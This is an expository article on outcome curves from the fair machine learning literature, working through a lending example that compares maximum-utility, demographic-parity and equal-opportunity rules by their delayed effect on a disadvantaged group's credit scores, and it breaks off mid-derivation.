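# Outcome curves for comparing fairness criteria: expected change in a group's outcome against its selection rate

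## Selection decisions, scores and the fairness criteria being compared

An outcome curve plots the expected change in a group's average outcome, such as its mean credit score, against the share of the group that an institution selects. The selection may be for a loan, a job advertisement or a university place. Liu, Dean and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the curve in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Researchers had already proposed many fairness criteria, which are statistical conditions meant to prevent automated decisions from discriminating between groups. Liu, Dean and colleagues asked whether meeting these criteria leaves disadvantaged people better off once the decisions have taken effect.

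The paper's main example is a bank that lends to two groups whose credit scores have different distributions. Group A is the disadvantaged group throughout, and group B is the other.

### Scores and the chance of success

A score x is a number that summarises how likely a person is to succeed if selected. In lending, success means repaying the loan within a fixed period. The success probability ρ(x) is the chance that a selected person with score x succeeds, and it rises with the score. The population share g_A is the fraction of the population in group A, and g_B = 1 − g_A is the fraction in group B. Within group A, π_A(x) is the share of people with score x, and π_B(x) is the corresponding share within group B.

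Two groups' score distributions can differ widely. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the Federal Reserve matched the credit records of 301,536 Americans, sampled in 2003, with demographic data. About 30 per cent of black people were in the lowest tenth of one commercial score, compared with fewer than 8 per cent of non-Hispanic white people. The highest tenth included 1.7 per cent of black people and 12 per cent of white people.

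Liu and colleagues let these distributions differ between the groups but use a single function ρ(x) for both, so two people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to. This is a simplification, because the Federal Reserve found that black borrowers on average had more delinquencies than other borrowers with similar scores, and that Asian borrowers had fewer than their scores predicted. Within every group it examined, though, a higher score went with fewer serious delinquencies.

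*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the same credit records to compare two profit-seeking banks. One sets the most profitable cut-off for each racial group separately, and the other uses one cut-off for everybody. The second bank earns 99.3 per cent of the first bank's profit, so using a single ρ(x) for all groups is a tolerable approximation for estimating a lender's profit. The comparison does not show whether it is also tolerable for estimating what happens to borrowers.

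### Selection rates, thresholds and utility

The bank's policy for group A assigns to each score a probability τ_A(x) of getting a loan. The selection rate β_A is the share of the group that the bank selects, summed over all scores:

β_A = Σ π_A(x) τ_A(x)

A threshold policy selects everyone above a cut-off score and nobody below it, with a lottery at the cut-off if needed. A lottery may be needed because many people can have the same score. Suppose 30 per cent of a group scores above 650 and another 10 per cent scores exactly 650. Without a lottery, the selection rate can be 30 or 40 per cent, but nothing in between. To reach 35 per cent, the bank lends to everyone above 650 and to half of those at 650, chosen by lottery.

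With the lottery available, each selection rate from zero to one corresponds to exactly one threshold policy in a given group, if policies that differ only at scores nobody has count as the same. If the bank selects 35 per cent of group A, for example, that rate determines whom it selects, except for the outcome of the lottery. This is why an outcome curve needs only the selection rate on its horizontal axis.

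Utility u(x) is the bank's expected gain from selecting a person with score x. If u₊ is the profit on a loan that the borrower repays and u₋ is the loss, a negative number, on one that ends in default, then

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

The bank breaks even where u(x) = 0. A default usually costs far more than a repaid loan earns, because the bank can lose the sum it lent but gains only the interest, so the break-even point sits at a high probability of repayment. Hardt and colleagues took a cut-off of 620, common for prime-rate loans in the United States, at which 82 per cent of people avoided default. A lender who breaks even there must regard a default as about four and a half times as costly as a repayment is profitable. (Their figure counts default on any of a person's accounts. The default rate on a single new loan at that score is much lower, around 2 per cent.)

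Total utility adds up the gains over both groups and weights each group by its population share:

U = g_A Σ π_A(x) τ_A(x) u(x) + g_B Σ π_B(x) τ_B(x) u(x)

Because u(x) rises with the score, a bank that lends to a given share of a group does best by choosing the highest scorers, so the analysis can consider only threshold policies. The weights g_A and g_B become important once a fairness criterion links the two groups, because the bank's decision then depends more on the group that supplies more of its customers.

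One more quantity is necessary. The true positive rate is the share of a group's would-be repayers whom the bank selects:

TPR_A = Σ π_A(x) ρ(x) τ_A(x) / Σ π_A(x) ρ(x)

The true positive rate for group A is the share of the group that gets a loan and repays it, divided by the share that would repay if everyone got a loan. It is easily confused with the repayment rate among borrowers. If 60 people in a group of 100 would repay, and the bank lends to 45 people of whom 42 repay, the true positive rate is 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent. The repayment rate among borrowers is 42 out of 45, or 93 per cent. A bank can calculate the repayment rate from its own records, but it has to estimate the true positive rate because nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

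### The three rules

In all three rules the bank maximises U. They differ in the condition that its policy has to meet.

Under the **maximum-utility rule** there is no condition:

maximise U

The bank lends to everyone with u(x) above zero and to no one with u(x) below it. Because ρ(x) is the same function for both groups, they have the same cut-off, however their scores are distributed. The obvious reason for this rule is profit, but it can also be defended as fair. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied the detention of defendants before trial and proved that the best unconstrained rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. They pointed out that such a rule holds every individual to the same standard regardless of race.

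Applying the same cut-off score to every group can produce very unequal results. In the credit data used by Hardt and colleagues, among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cut-off of 620.

**Demographic parity** requires the bank to select both groups at the same rate:

maximise U subject to β_A = β_B

Demographic parity requires a bank to accept the same share of applicants from each group. Its supporters argue that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. If a single cut-off would admit a larger share of group B than of group A, the bank has to use a lower cut-off for A.

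Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a decision-maker can select equal percentages from two groups while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out lending to exactly the people who will repay, even if the lender can predict perfectly who they are. The textbook chapter adds that a company that hires carelessly from one group will later see worse performance in that group, which gives the group a bad track record. Such carelessness cannot occur in the model of Liu and colleagues, where the bank always takes the highest scorers in each group. However, a lower cut-off in group A still brings in people who are less likely to repay, which is a milder form of the same problem.

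**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a replacement, looks only at people who would succeed:

maximise U subject to TPR_A = TPR_B

The rationale given for equal opportunity is that people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The criterion does not restrict how a bank treats people who would default. A perfect forecaster satisfies it because the true positive rate is then 100 per cent in both groups, so a bank can reduce the cost of compliance by forecasting better. On the credit data, with a break-even repayment rate of 82 per cent, the lender kept 92.8 per cent of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8 per cent under demographic parity.

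Both fairness criteria generally force the bank to use different cut-offs for different groups, which may bring legal challenges.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Hardt and colleagues judged each rule by the share of creditworthy people in each group who would get a loan and by the lender's profit. Both measures describe only the moment of the bank's decision, not what happens to the borrowers afterward.

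The omission was normal in the field. According to *Classification*, the usual mathematical set-up treats a population as a fixed distribution that no decision can alter, an assumption that is often false in practice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues called the quantity they maximised "immediate utility" because it ignores the long-term effects of a decision rule. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, observe that researchers still commonly weigh performance against fairness on static historical data, although each policy is later applied to a population it has changed.

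The omission is serious in lending, because a loan can harm the person who receives it. Repaying usually raises a borrower's credit score, while defaulting lowers it and loses the bank money. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) reports that the scores of borrowers who defaulted on federal student loans fell by 91 points on average, from 567 to 476, between the third quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. A default typically stays on a person's record for seven years, and most of these borrowers will have no access to traditional credit in that time. Part of the 91-point fall may be due to other debts, since 56 per cent of the defaulters with a credit card had missed payments on one.

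The size of the fall also depends on the borrower's starting score. In the New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), borrowers who had newly fallen at least 90 days behind on a student loan lost an average of 74 points if they started below 620, 140 points if they started between 620 and 719, and 177 points if they started above 720. Many borrowers in the higher groups also lost access to credit, whereas access changed little for the lowest group, because most lenders would probably have turned them down already.

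A criterion that raises group A's selection rate can therefore harm some of the group's members. To lend to more people in the group, the bank has to accept lower scores, which adds borrowers with a lower ρ(x). Some of them will repay and gain from a loan that the maximum-utility rule would have denied them. Others will default and be worse off than if the bank had refused. Comparing selection rates treats every loan as a benefit, and comparing true positive rates leaves out the borrowers who default, so neither comparison shows whether the gains outweigh the losses in the group's average.

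Liu and colleagues wrote that fairness criteria were commonly assumed to promote the long-term well-being of the groups they protect, often without a rigorous argument. They asked when the two criteria benefit the disadvantaged group, when the criteria do better than unconstrained selection, and when profit maximisation itself serves the borrower's interest. They modelled a single round of decisions and the change in scores that follows. They compared the three rules in one picture using the outcome curve, which typically rises and then falls as the selection rate grows.

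Liu and colleagues intended the model to apply beyond banks. In their advertising example, an agency uses a score for interest in the product to choose who sees an advertisement, and an uninterested person who sees it may become even less interested. In their college example, a university uses a preparedness score to admit applicants, and success or failure there affects a student's later prospects, although they doubted that one number could hold enough information about a student.

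## How an outcome curve is built

Drawing a group's outcome curve requires the group's score distribution π(x), the probability ρ(x) that a borrower with score x succeeds, and the outcome function Δ(x), which is the expected change in that borrower's score if they are selected.

### The effect of a loan on one borrower

Liu and colleagues suppose that a borrower's credit score rises by a fixed number of points, c₊, after repayment and changes by a negative number, c₋, after default. The expected change for a borrower at score x is then

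Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The calculations with credit data use a gain of 75 points for repayment and a penalty of 150 for default. A borrower with a 60 per cent chance of repaying can therefore expect a change of 0.60 × 75 − 0.40 × 150 = −15 points. The loan lowers this person's expected score even though repayment is more likely than default.

The borrower's break-even point is the chance of repayment at which Δ(x) is zero. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general formula, which in the present notation is

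ρ = −c₋ / (c₊ − c₋)

With a gain of 75 and a penalty of 150, the break-even chance is 150/225, or two-thirds. Only the ratio of penalty to gain affects this result. If a repayment added 10 points and a default removed 20, each person's expected change would be smaller but would have the same sign.

As an example, suppose that everyone in group A has a score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, where each number labels a band of credit scores. Δ(x) is measured in ordinary credit-score points, and a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

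| Score x | Chance of repayment ρ(x) | Expected change Δ(x), in points | Share of group A, π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | +66 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.92 | +57 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.76 | +21 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −15 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −60 | 0.40 |

Only 30 per cent of the group has a better than two-in-three chance of repaying. For the other 70 per cent, a loan does more harm than good on average.

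### From single loans to the group's average

The mean change Δμ adds up the expected changes of everyone who gets a loan:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here τ(x) is the chance that the bank selects a person with score x. If the bank lends to everyone with a score of 4 or 5 and to nobody else, then Δμ = 0.10 × 66 + 0.10 × 57 = 12.3 points.

The Δμ of 12.3 is an average over the whole group, including the 80 per cent who get no loan. Among borrowers alone, the average change is 61.5 points. If the bank also lends to the people with score 3, the average among borrowers falls to 48 points because these people gain less than the existing borrowers, but Δμ rises to 14.4 because they still gain something.

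Counting repayments and defaults separately gives the same result. With the cut-off at score 4, 18.8 per cent of the group borrows and repays, and 1.2 per cent borrows and defaults. Repayments raise the group's average by 0.188 × 75 = 14.1 points and defaults lower it by 0.012 × 150 = 1.8, for a net gain of 12.3 points.

Liu and colleagues remark that many of their results also hold if Δμ is some measure of the group's well-being other than a change in score. Δμ can also include outside influences on individual scores, such as a tendency for extreme scores to drift back toward the mean, as long as these influences leave the group's average unchanged.

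### One threshold policy for each selection rate

Δμ depends on the bank's whole policy, which in the example consists of five probabilities. Under a threshold policy, the selection rate β alone determines all five.

To see why, imagine the members of the group in a queue, with the highest scores at the front. The bank lends from the front until it has reached the share β, and the score at which it stops is the cut-off c. In the lottery at the cut-off, each person's chance γ of a loan is

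γ = (β − share of the group above c) / π(c)

At a selection rate of β = 0.44, everyone in group A with a score of 3, 4 or 5 gets a loan. They make up 30 per cent of the group. The other 14 per cent must come from the 30 per cent with score 2, so each person with that score has a chance of 0.14/0.30, or about 47 per cent, of getting a loan.

The same steps work for every selection rate β from zero to one. Two different threshold policies can't have the same rate, because the more generous one lends to everyone the stricter one does and to some other people too. Each β therefore has one value of Δμ, and the outcome curve is the graph of Δμ(β).

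Without the restriction to threshold policies, a selection rate would reveal little about the outcome. A bank that lends to 30 per cent of group A can produce very different results:

- If it takes the highest scorers, Δμ is +14.4.
- If it draws names by lottery from the whole group, Δμ is −4.2.
- If it takes only people with score 1, Δμ is −18.

Liu and colleagues prove that when Δ(x) rises strictly with the score, the threshold policy gives the highest Δμ that is possible at any given selection rate. Their proof uses convex analysis, but the reason is visible in a simple exchange. Under any other policy, the bank turns away some people at a higher score while it lends to others at a lower score. Let it move a small share ε of the loans from the lower score x to the higher score x′. The selection rate stays the same, and Δμ changes by

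ε × (Δ(x′) − Δ(x))

Moving a loan from a lower score to a higher one raises Δμ because Δ rises with the score. In group A, moving loans for 1 per cent of the group from score 2 to score 3 raises Δμ by 0.01 × (21 + 15) = 0.36 points. The bank can keep making such exchanges until nobody without a loan has a higher score than a borrower, which gives it a threshold policy.

At any fixed selection rate, lending to the highest scorers is best for the bank and also gives the group its best average outcome. The bank's and the group's interests can therefore conflict over how many people should get loans, but not over who should get them first.

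This agreement comes from the assumption that a single score ranks people both by their value to the bank and by their own gain. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, dropped the assumption. Their paper, whose authors include all five authors of the original study, gives each person one number p for the expected profit and another number w for the change in welfare. If a policymaker puts a weight of α on welfare, the best policy selects everyone for whom

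(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0

The order in which people should get loans now depends on α. A borrower with a middling credit score who needs the money for training might gain far more than a safe borrower who has savings. A cut-off on the bank's score would then miss some of the people who would benefit most, and the outcome curve would understate what the group could gain at a given selection rate.

### The slope and the shape of the curve

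Suppose the bank raises its selection rate from β to β + ε, where ε is very small. Everyone who already had a loan keeps it. The new borrowers all come from the cut-off score c, because that is where the queue had stopped. They make up a share ε of the group, and each of them has an expected change of Δ(c), so Δμ changes by ε × Δ(c). Dividing by ε gives the slope:

slope of the outcome curve at β = Δ(c)

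The slope is thus the expected change for the next person to be selected. For group A, the curve has five straight segments, one for each score.

| Selection rate β | Lowest score with loans | Slope of the stretch up to β | Share that borrows and repays | Share that borrows and defaults | Mean change Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | +66 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 6.6 |
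| 0.2 | 4 | +57 | 0.188 | 0.012 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | +21 | 0.264 | 0.036 | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | −15 | 0.444 | 0.156 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −60 | 0.604 | 0.396 | −14.1 |

The curve's slope changes at each corner between two stretches. At β = 0.3, for instance, the slope is +21 on the left, where the last borrower selected has score 3, and −15 on the right, where the next borrower has score 2.

The slopes in the table fall from +66 to −60 without ever rising. This must happen whenever Δ(x) rises with the score, because a higher selection rate means a lower cut-off and therefore a smaller Δ(c). A curve whose slope never increases is concave, meaning it never bends upward.

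Because an outcome curve is concave, it can have only one peak, or one flat top if Δ(x) is zero at some score. Once it starts to fall, it keeps falling. If it rises at first, it can return to zero at most once.

The outcome function Δ(x) determines the slopes of the curve, and the distribution π(x) determines the length of each stretch. If two groups have the same ρ(x) and the same gains and penalties, their curves have the same slopes in the same order and differ only in the length of each stretch.

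Real credit scores do not fit this description perfectly because they have a maximum and a minimum, so Liu and colleagues adjust Δ(x) at the ends of the scale. The simulation library WhyNot, which implements their lending model, keeps all scores between 300 and 850, so a borrower at 820 can gain at most 30 points. If this borrower has a 98 per cent chance of repaying, the expected change is 26.4 points, compared with 70.5 for someone at 770 with the same chance. The curve may therefore be less steep at first than it is later.

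A borrower at the lower limit of 300 who defaults cannot lose any points, so Δ(300) cannot be negative, and the curve may turn upward at its right-hand end. This upturn comes from the scale and does not show that such loans are harmless, since borrowers who default still have debts they cannot pay.

Valdrighi and colleagues found another irregularity in the Federal Reserve's data. Repayment rates do not rise at every step of the score, so Δ(x) does not either. All these departures from concavity matter more when many of the group's members have the affected scores. The five-score example leaves these departures out.

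### The marked rates and the regions between them

Liu and colleagues mark four selection rates on the curve of the disadvantaged group.

**The peak, β\*,** is the selection rate at which Δμ is highest. The curve rises as long as the next person selected gains on average, so β\* is the share of the group whose chance of repayment is above the borrower's break-even point. In group A, this is the 30 per cent with scores of 3 or more, so β\* = 0.3, and Δμ at that rate is 14.4.

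**The harm threshold, β0,** is the rate at which the curve returns to zero. At β = 0.6, the group's average is still 9.9 points higher than before. Beyond that rate, the bank adds people with score 1, and the slope is −60. The curve therefore reaches zero after a further 9.9/60 = 0.165, so β0 = 0.765. At this rate, some borrowers' gains cancel out others' losses, which Liu and colleagues call stagnation.

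The harm threshold is at a much higher selection rate than the peak. At every rate between the two, the bank lends to some people whom the loan leaves worse off on average, but the gains of higher-ranked applicants keep the group's average above its starting level.

**The maximum-utility rate** is the share of the group that the bank selects when no fairness criterion applies. If the bank makes a profit on average only from people with scores of 4 and 5, it lends to 20 per cent of group A, and Δμ is 12.3.

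**The matching rate, β̄,** is the higher selection rate at which Δμ is the same as under the maximum-utility rule. Between β = 0.2 and the peak at β = 0.30, selecting people with score 3 raises Δμ by 0.10 × 21 = 2.1 points. Beyond the peak, selecting people with score 2 lowers Δμ by 15 points per unit of β, which cancels the gain after a further 2.1/15 = 0.14, so β̄ = 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44.

These four rates divide the horizontal axis into regions. Relative harm and relative improvement compare a policy with the maximum-utility rule, while active harm compares it with the group's average before any lending.

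| Selection rate in group A | Mean change Δμ | Region |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | between 0 and 12.3 | relative harm |
| between 0.2 and 0.44 | above 12.3, at most 14.4 | relative improvement |
| between 0.44 and 0.765 | between 12.3 and 0 | relative harm |
| above 0.765 | below 0 | active harm, and also relative harm |

Relative harm occurs on both sides of the region of improvement. Below a selection rate of 0.2, the bank refuses people who would very probably repay and see their scores rise. Above 0.44, it lends to so many people with poor prospects that their losses outweigh the group's gains from loans to people with score 3.

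In the third region, "harm" is relative to the maximum-utility rule. A bank that lends to 60 per cent of group A raises the group's average score by 9.9 points, but Liu and colleagues classify this as relative harm because the maximum-utility rule would have raised it by 12.3. Compared with no lending, the policy would count as a benefit. Unlike the boundary at β0, the boundary at β̄ depends on what the bank would otherwise have done.

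The region of relative improvement exists because some people would, on average, gain from a loan that would lose the bank money. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call them "investment candidates". In group A they are the 10 per cent with score 3, whom the bank selects as the selection rate rises from the maximum-utility rate to the peak of the curve.

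Jabbari and Wang also define the reverse case, "extractive candidates", who would lose on average but from whom the bank would profit. If the bank in the example made money on score 2, its maximum-utility rate would be 0.6, far to the right of the peak, and the group's outcome could improve only if the bank made fewer loans. In their main model, they follow Liu and colleagues in assuming that the bank is strict enough that no extractive candidates exist.

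### Groups with much to gain and groups with nothing to gain

Liu and colleagues draw one curve for a group with much potential for gain and another for a group with none. Changing the shares in the five-score example while keeping ρ(x) and Δ(x) fixed produces both cases.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a group C has score 5, 20 per cent has score 4, 50 per cent has score 3, and scores 2 and 1 have 5 per cent each. The maximum-utility rule lends to 40 per cent of the group and raises its average by 24.6 points. At the peak, where β is 0.9, the increase is 35.1 points. Lending to everybody raises the average by 31.4 points, which is still more than under the maximum-utility rule. Group C therefore has no harm threshold and no matching rate, and a fairness criterion cannot lower its average by requiring too many loans.

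A group whose curve rises at first has a harm threshold if Δμ is negative when the bank lends to everyone. This happens when the average chance of repayment among all the group's members is below the borrower's break-even point of two-thirds. The average is 60.4 per cent in group A and 80.6 per cent in group C.

In another group, D, 10 per cent of people have score 5, 10 per cent have score 4, nobody has score 3, 40 per cent have score 2 and 40 per cent have score 1. The curve peaks at β = 0.2, which is also the maximum-utility rate. Every loan beyond that rate lowers the group's average, and active harm begins at 0.705. There is no region of relative improvement, because the matching rate and the maximum-utility rate are the same. Liu and colleagues word the definition of β̄ to allow for this in a shorter version of their paper, published in 2019. If a group had only scores 1 and 2, its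 curve would fall from the start and any lending would be active harm.

A bank that follows the maximum-utility rule gets the same results in groups A and D. It lends to 20 per cent of each group, the same share of borrowers repays, and Δμ is 12.3 in both. If the bank lends to a further 10 per cent of each group, the average rises by 2.1 points in group A and falls by 1.5 in group D. The bank cannot predict this difference from records of past loans, because it has to know how many people are at each score below its cut-off and how likely they are to repay.

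A group's potential for gain also depends on how well the score separates people who would repay from people who would not. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, studied this for calibrated scores. If a score is calibrated, then, for example, 70 per cent of the people with a predicted repayment chance of 0.7 repay. They compared such a score with a refinement of it, a more informative score that keeps all the information in the old one. At any fixed selection rate, the refinement gives a true positive rate and a repayment rate among borrowers that are at least as high as before.

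Their result carries over to the outcome curve. With a gain of 75 and a penalty of 150, the mean change is

Δμ = 225 × (share that borrows and repays) − 150β

If β stays fixed and the share that borrows and repays does not fall, Δμ does not fall either. So if the gain and the penalty are the same for everyone, a more informative score can raise the curve but never lower it.

Suppose the bank learns to divide the people with score 2 in group A into halves, one with an 80 per cent chance of repaying and the other with a 40 per cent chance. The people haven't changed, and their average chance of repayment is still 60 per cent, but the half more likely to repay now has an expected gain of 30 points per loan. The peak of the curve moves from 14.4 points at β = 0.3 to 18.9 points at β = 0.45. The right-hand end stays at −14.1 points, because information about individuals makes no difference when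 everyone gets a loan.

Garg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a lender predicts perfectly who will repay in one group but gives everyone in the other the same 50 per cent chance. If half of each group would repay, then with the gains and penalties used here, the curve of the perfectly predicted group climbs to 37.5 points at β = 0.5. The other group's curve is a straight line that falls from zero to −37.5 at β = 1, so that group appears to gain nothing from loans. Garg and colleagues say it can be hard or even impossible to tell whether a group's members are really less predictable or whether the lender lost information about them while producing the score.

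## How the utility maxima fix selection rates and thresholds

An outcome curve gives the mean change Δμ at every selection rate. The bank chooses the rate that maximises its own utility under whatever fairness criterion it has to meet, so Liu and colleagues draw a second set of curves, which plot the bank's total utility against the selection rate in group A.

### The bank's utility in the example

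Suppose the bank gains 1 unit on every repaid loan and loses 4 on every default. Its expected gain from a borrower with score x is then

u(x) = ρ(x) − 4(1 − ρ(x)) = 5ρ(x) − 4

The bank breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of repayment, whereas a borrower breaks even at two-thirds. People with score 3 repay 76 per cent of the time, which is between the two.

Group A makes up 20 per cent of the population and has the same scores as before. Most of group B has a score of 4 or 5.

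| Score x | Chance of repayment ρ(x) | Bank's utility u(x) | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.76 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Let U_A(β) be the bank's utility per member of group A when it lends to the highest-scoring share β. By the same argument as for the outcome curve, its slope is the marginal utility u(c), where c is the cut-off score, and it never bends upward. The same is true of U_B, and total utility is

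U = g_A U_A(β_A) + g_B U_B(β_B)

### One utility curve for each rule

Total utility depends on two selection rates, so a graph against β_A needs some assumption about β_B. Each rule supplies its own:

- Under the maximum-utility rule, the bank can set the two rates independently. Liu and colleagues hold β_B at its most profitable value while β_A varies.
- Under demographic parity, β_B equals β_A.
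- Under equal opportunity, β_B is the rate at which group B has the same true positive rate as group A.

In each case the bank only has to choose a single number. The table gives total utility per member of the population at several values of β_A, with the highest utility for each rule in bold.

| Selection rate in A | Maximum utility | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.448 | 0 | 0 |
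| 0.2 | **0.476** | 0.156 | 0.210 |
| 0.3 | 0.472 | 0.216 | 0.280 |
| 0.6 | 0.412 | 0.316 | **0.356** |
| 0.8 | 0.332 | **0.332** | 0.330 |
| 1.0 | 0.252 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Liu and colleagues plot group A's outcome curve above the utility curves in a two-panel figure, with β_A on both horizontal axes. To find a rule's effect on group A, a reader locates the peak of that rule's utility curve and reads the outcome curve directly above it. In the example, the utility curves peak at 0.2 for maximum utility, 0.6 for equal opportunity and 0.8 for demographic parity, and the outcome curve's values at those rates are 12.3, 9.9 and −2.1 points.

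Each selection rate corresponds to one threshold policy, so the position of the peak determines both the rate and the threshold. The height of the peak measures the bank's profit and does not affect group A's outcome. That profit is 75 per cent of the maximum under equal opportunity and 70 per cent under demographic parity.

### Constraints as lines in the plane of the two rates

In another figure, Liu and colleagues put β_A on the horizontal axis and β_B on the vertical axis, so every pair of threshold policies is a point in a square. Total utility can be pictured as a hill above the square, with its peak at β_A = 0.2 and β_B = 0.8 in the example.

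Without constraints, the bank chooses the pair of selection rates with the highest utility. Demographic parity restricts it to the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Equal opportunity restricts it to a curve that also runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and, in the example, passes through (0.2, 0.285), (0.3, 0.400) and (0.6, 0.684). Under either criterion, the bank chooses the permitted pair with the highest utility. The utility curves in the two-panel figure show utility along the diagonal and the equal-opportunity curve, plotted against β_A. The maximum-utility curve shows utility along the horizontal line through the unconstrained optimum, holding the other group's rate at its optimum.

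The equal-opportunity path lies above the diagonal because would-be repayers are scarcer in group A and a larger share of them are near the top of the queue. If the bank lends to the top 20 per cent of group A, it reaches 31 per cent of that group's would-be repayers. The top 20 per cent of group B contains only 22 per cent of that group's would-be repayers, so the bank has to lend to more than 20 per cent of group B to reach the same share.

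The summit in the example lies above both paths. The bank can move from the summit to a permitted point by lending to a larger share of group A, a smaller share of group B, or both. It compares the marginal utilities of these options, which gives a condition for each rule.

### Maximum utility

With no constraint, the bank raises each group's rate for as long as the next borrower is profitable on average. In both groups it stops where

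u(c) = 0

The population shares do not appear in this condition, because a larger group A would multiply the profit from that group without changing which of its members are profitable.

With only five scores, u(x) jumps past zero instead of meeting it. Liu and colleagues allow for such jumps by comparing the slopes on either side of a rate. A rate is too low if the slope to its right is positive, and too high if the slope to its left is negative. In the example, the last borrowers whom the bank accepts have score 4 and bring in 0.6 each, while the next in the queue have score 3 and would lose it 0.2 each. The bank therefore stops after score 4 in both groups and selects

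β_A = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.2

β_B = 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.8

If a score had a utility of exactly zero, the bank would be indifferent about lending to people with that score. The optimal selection rates would then form an interval, which is why Liu and colleagues state their theorems in terms of a range of optimal rates for each rule.

### Demographic parity

Under demographic parity the bank chooses one rate β for both groups. If it raises β by ε, it adds a share ε of group A at that group's cut-off c_A and a share ε of group B at its cut-off c_B. Total utility changes by

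ε × [g_A u(c_A) + g_B u(c_B)]

The bank raises the common rate until the sum in brackets reaches zero. At that point, the losses on the next borrowers in one group equal the profits on the next borrowers in the other.

| Common rate β | u(c_A) | u(c_B) | 0.2 × u(c_A) + 0.8 × u(c_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
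| 0.3 to 0.4 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.56 |

The sum changes sign at β = 0.8, so the bank lends to 80 per cent of each group. In group B, it lends to everyone with a score of 4 or 5, the same people as under the maximum-utility rule. In group A, it lends to everyone with a score of 2 or more and to half of the people with a score of 1, chosen by lottery.

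### Why a small group moves further

Group A's rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and group B's does not change, because the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

In a population with 200 people in group A and 800 in group B, raising the common selection rate from 0.6 to 0.8 means the bank lends to 40 more people from group A and loses 2 on each, or 80 in total. It also lends to 160 more people from group B and gains 0.6 on each, or 96 in total. The bank accepts the large loss per loan in group A because there are few such loans and, under a common rate, it has to make them to reach the many good customers in group B.

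The bank could also equalise the selection rates by keeping group A's at 0.2 and cutting group B's to the same level. It would then turn away 480 profitable customers and lose 320 units of profit, compared with 144 units if it raised group A's rate to 0.8.

More generally, the common rate lies between the rates that the bank would choose for each group separately, because lending more is profitable in both groups below the lower rate and unprofitable in both above the higher one. The population shares determine where the common rate falls between them. As g_A shrinks toward zero, the condition becomes u(c_B) = 0, which is the maximum-utility condition for group B alone, so the bank lends to group A at the rate it would choose for group B. If the two groups in the example were equally large, the sum would already be negative just above β = 0.3 (0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.1). The bank would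 then lend to 30 per cent of each group, which is further from group B's separate rate than from group A's.

### Equal opportunity and the transfer function

Equal opportunity links the two groups through their true positive rates, so the bank needs to know how each group's selection rate translates into a true positive rate. Let ρ̄_A be the average chance of repayment in group A, which is 0.604, and let ρ̄_B be the average in group B:

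ρ̄_B = 0.40 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.878

Let T_A(β) be the true positive rate in group A when the bank lends to its top share β, and define T_B in the same way. Because every additional borrower has some chance of repaying, T_A rises steadily from zero to one, and each true positive rate corresponds to exactly one selection rate. The transfer function G converts a selection rate in group A into the selection rate in group B that has the same true positive rate:

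G(β) = T_B⁻¹(T_A(β))

Liu and colleagues' formula for G contains a misprint. Its inner map is given as T_A⁻¹, which turns a true positive rate into a selection rate, but β is already a selection rate. Their description of G in words is correct.

When β_A = 0.6, 44.4 per cent of group A borrow and repay, so the group's true positive rate is 0.444/0.604 = 0.735. To match it, 0.735 × 0.878 = 64.5 per cent of group B must borrow and repay. People with score 5 account for 0.40 × 0.96 = 38.4 per cent. The remaining 26.1 per cent must come from people with score 4, of whom 92 per cent repay, so the bank must lend to a further 0.261/0.92 = 28.4 per cent of the group. This gives G(0.6) = 0.40 + 0.284 = 0.684.

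The marginal condition needs one more step than under demographic parity. Define the weights

w_A(x) = ρ(x)/ρ̄_A and w_B(x) = ρ(x)/ρ̄_B

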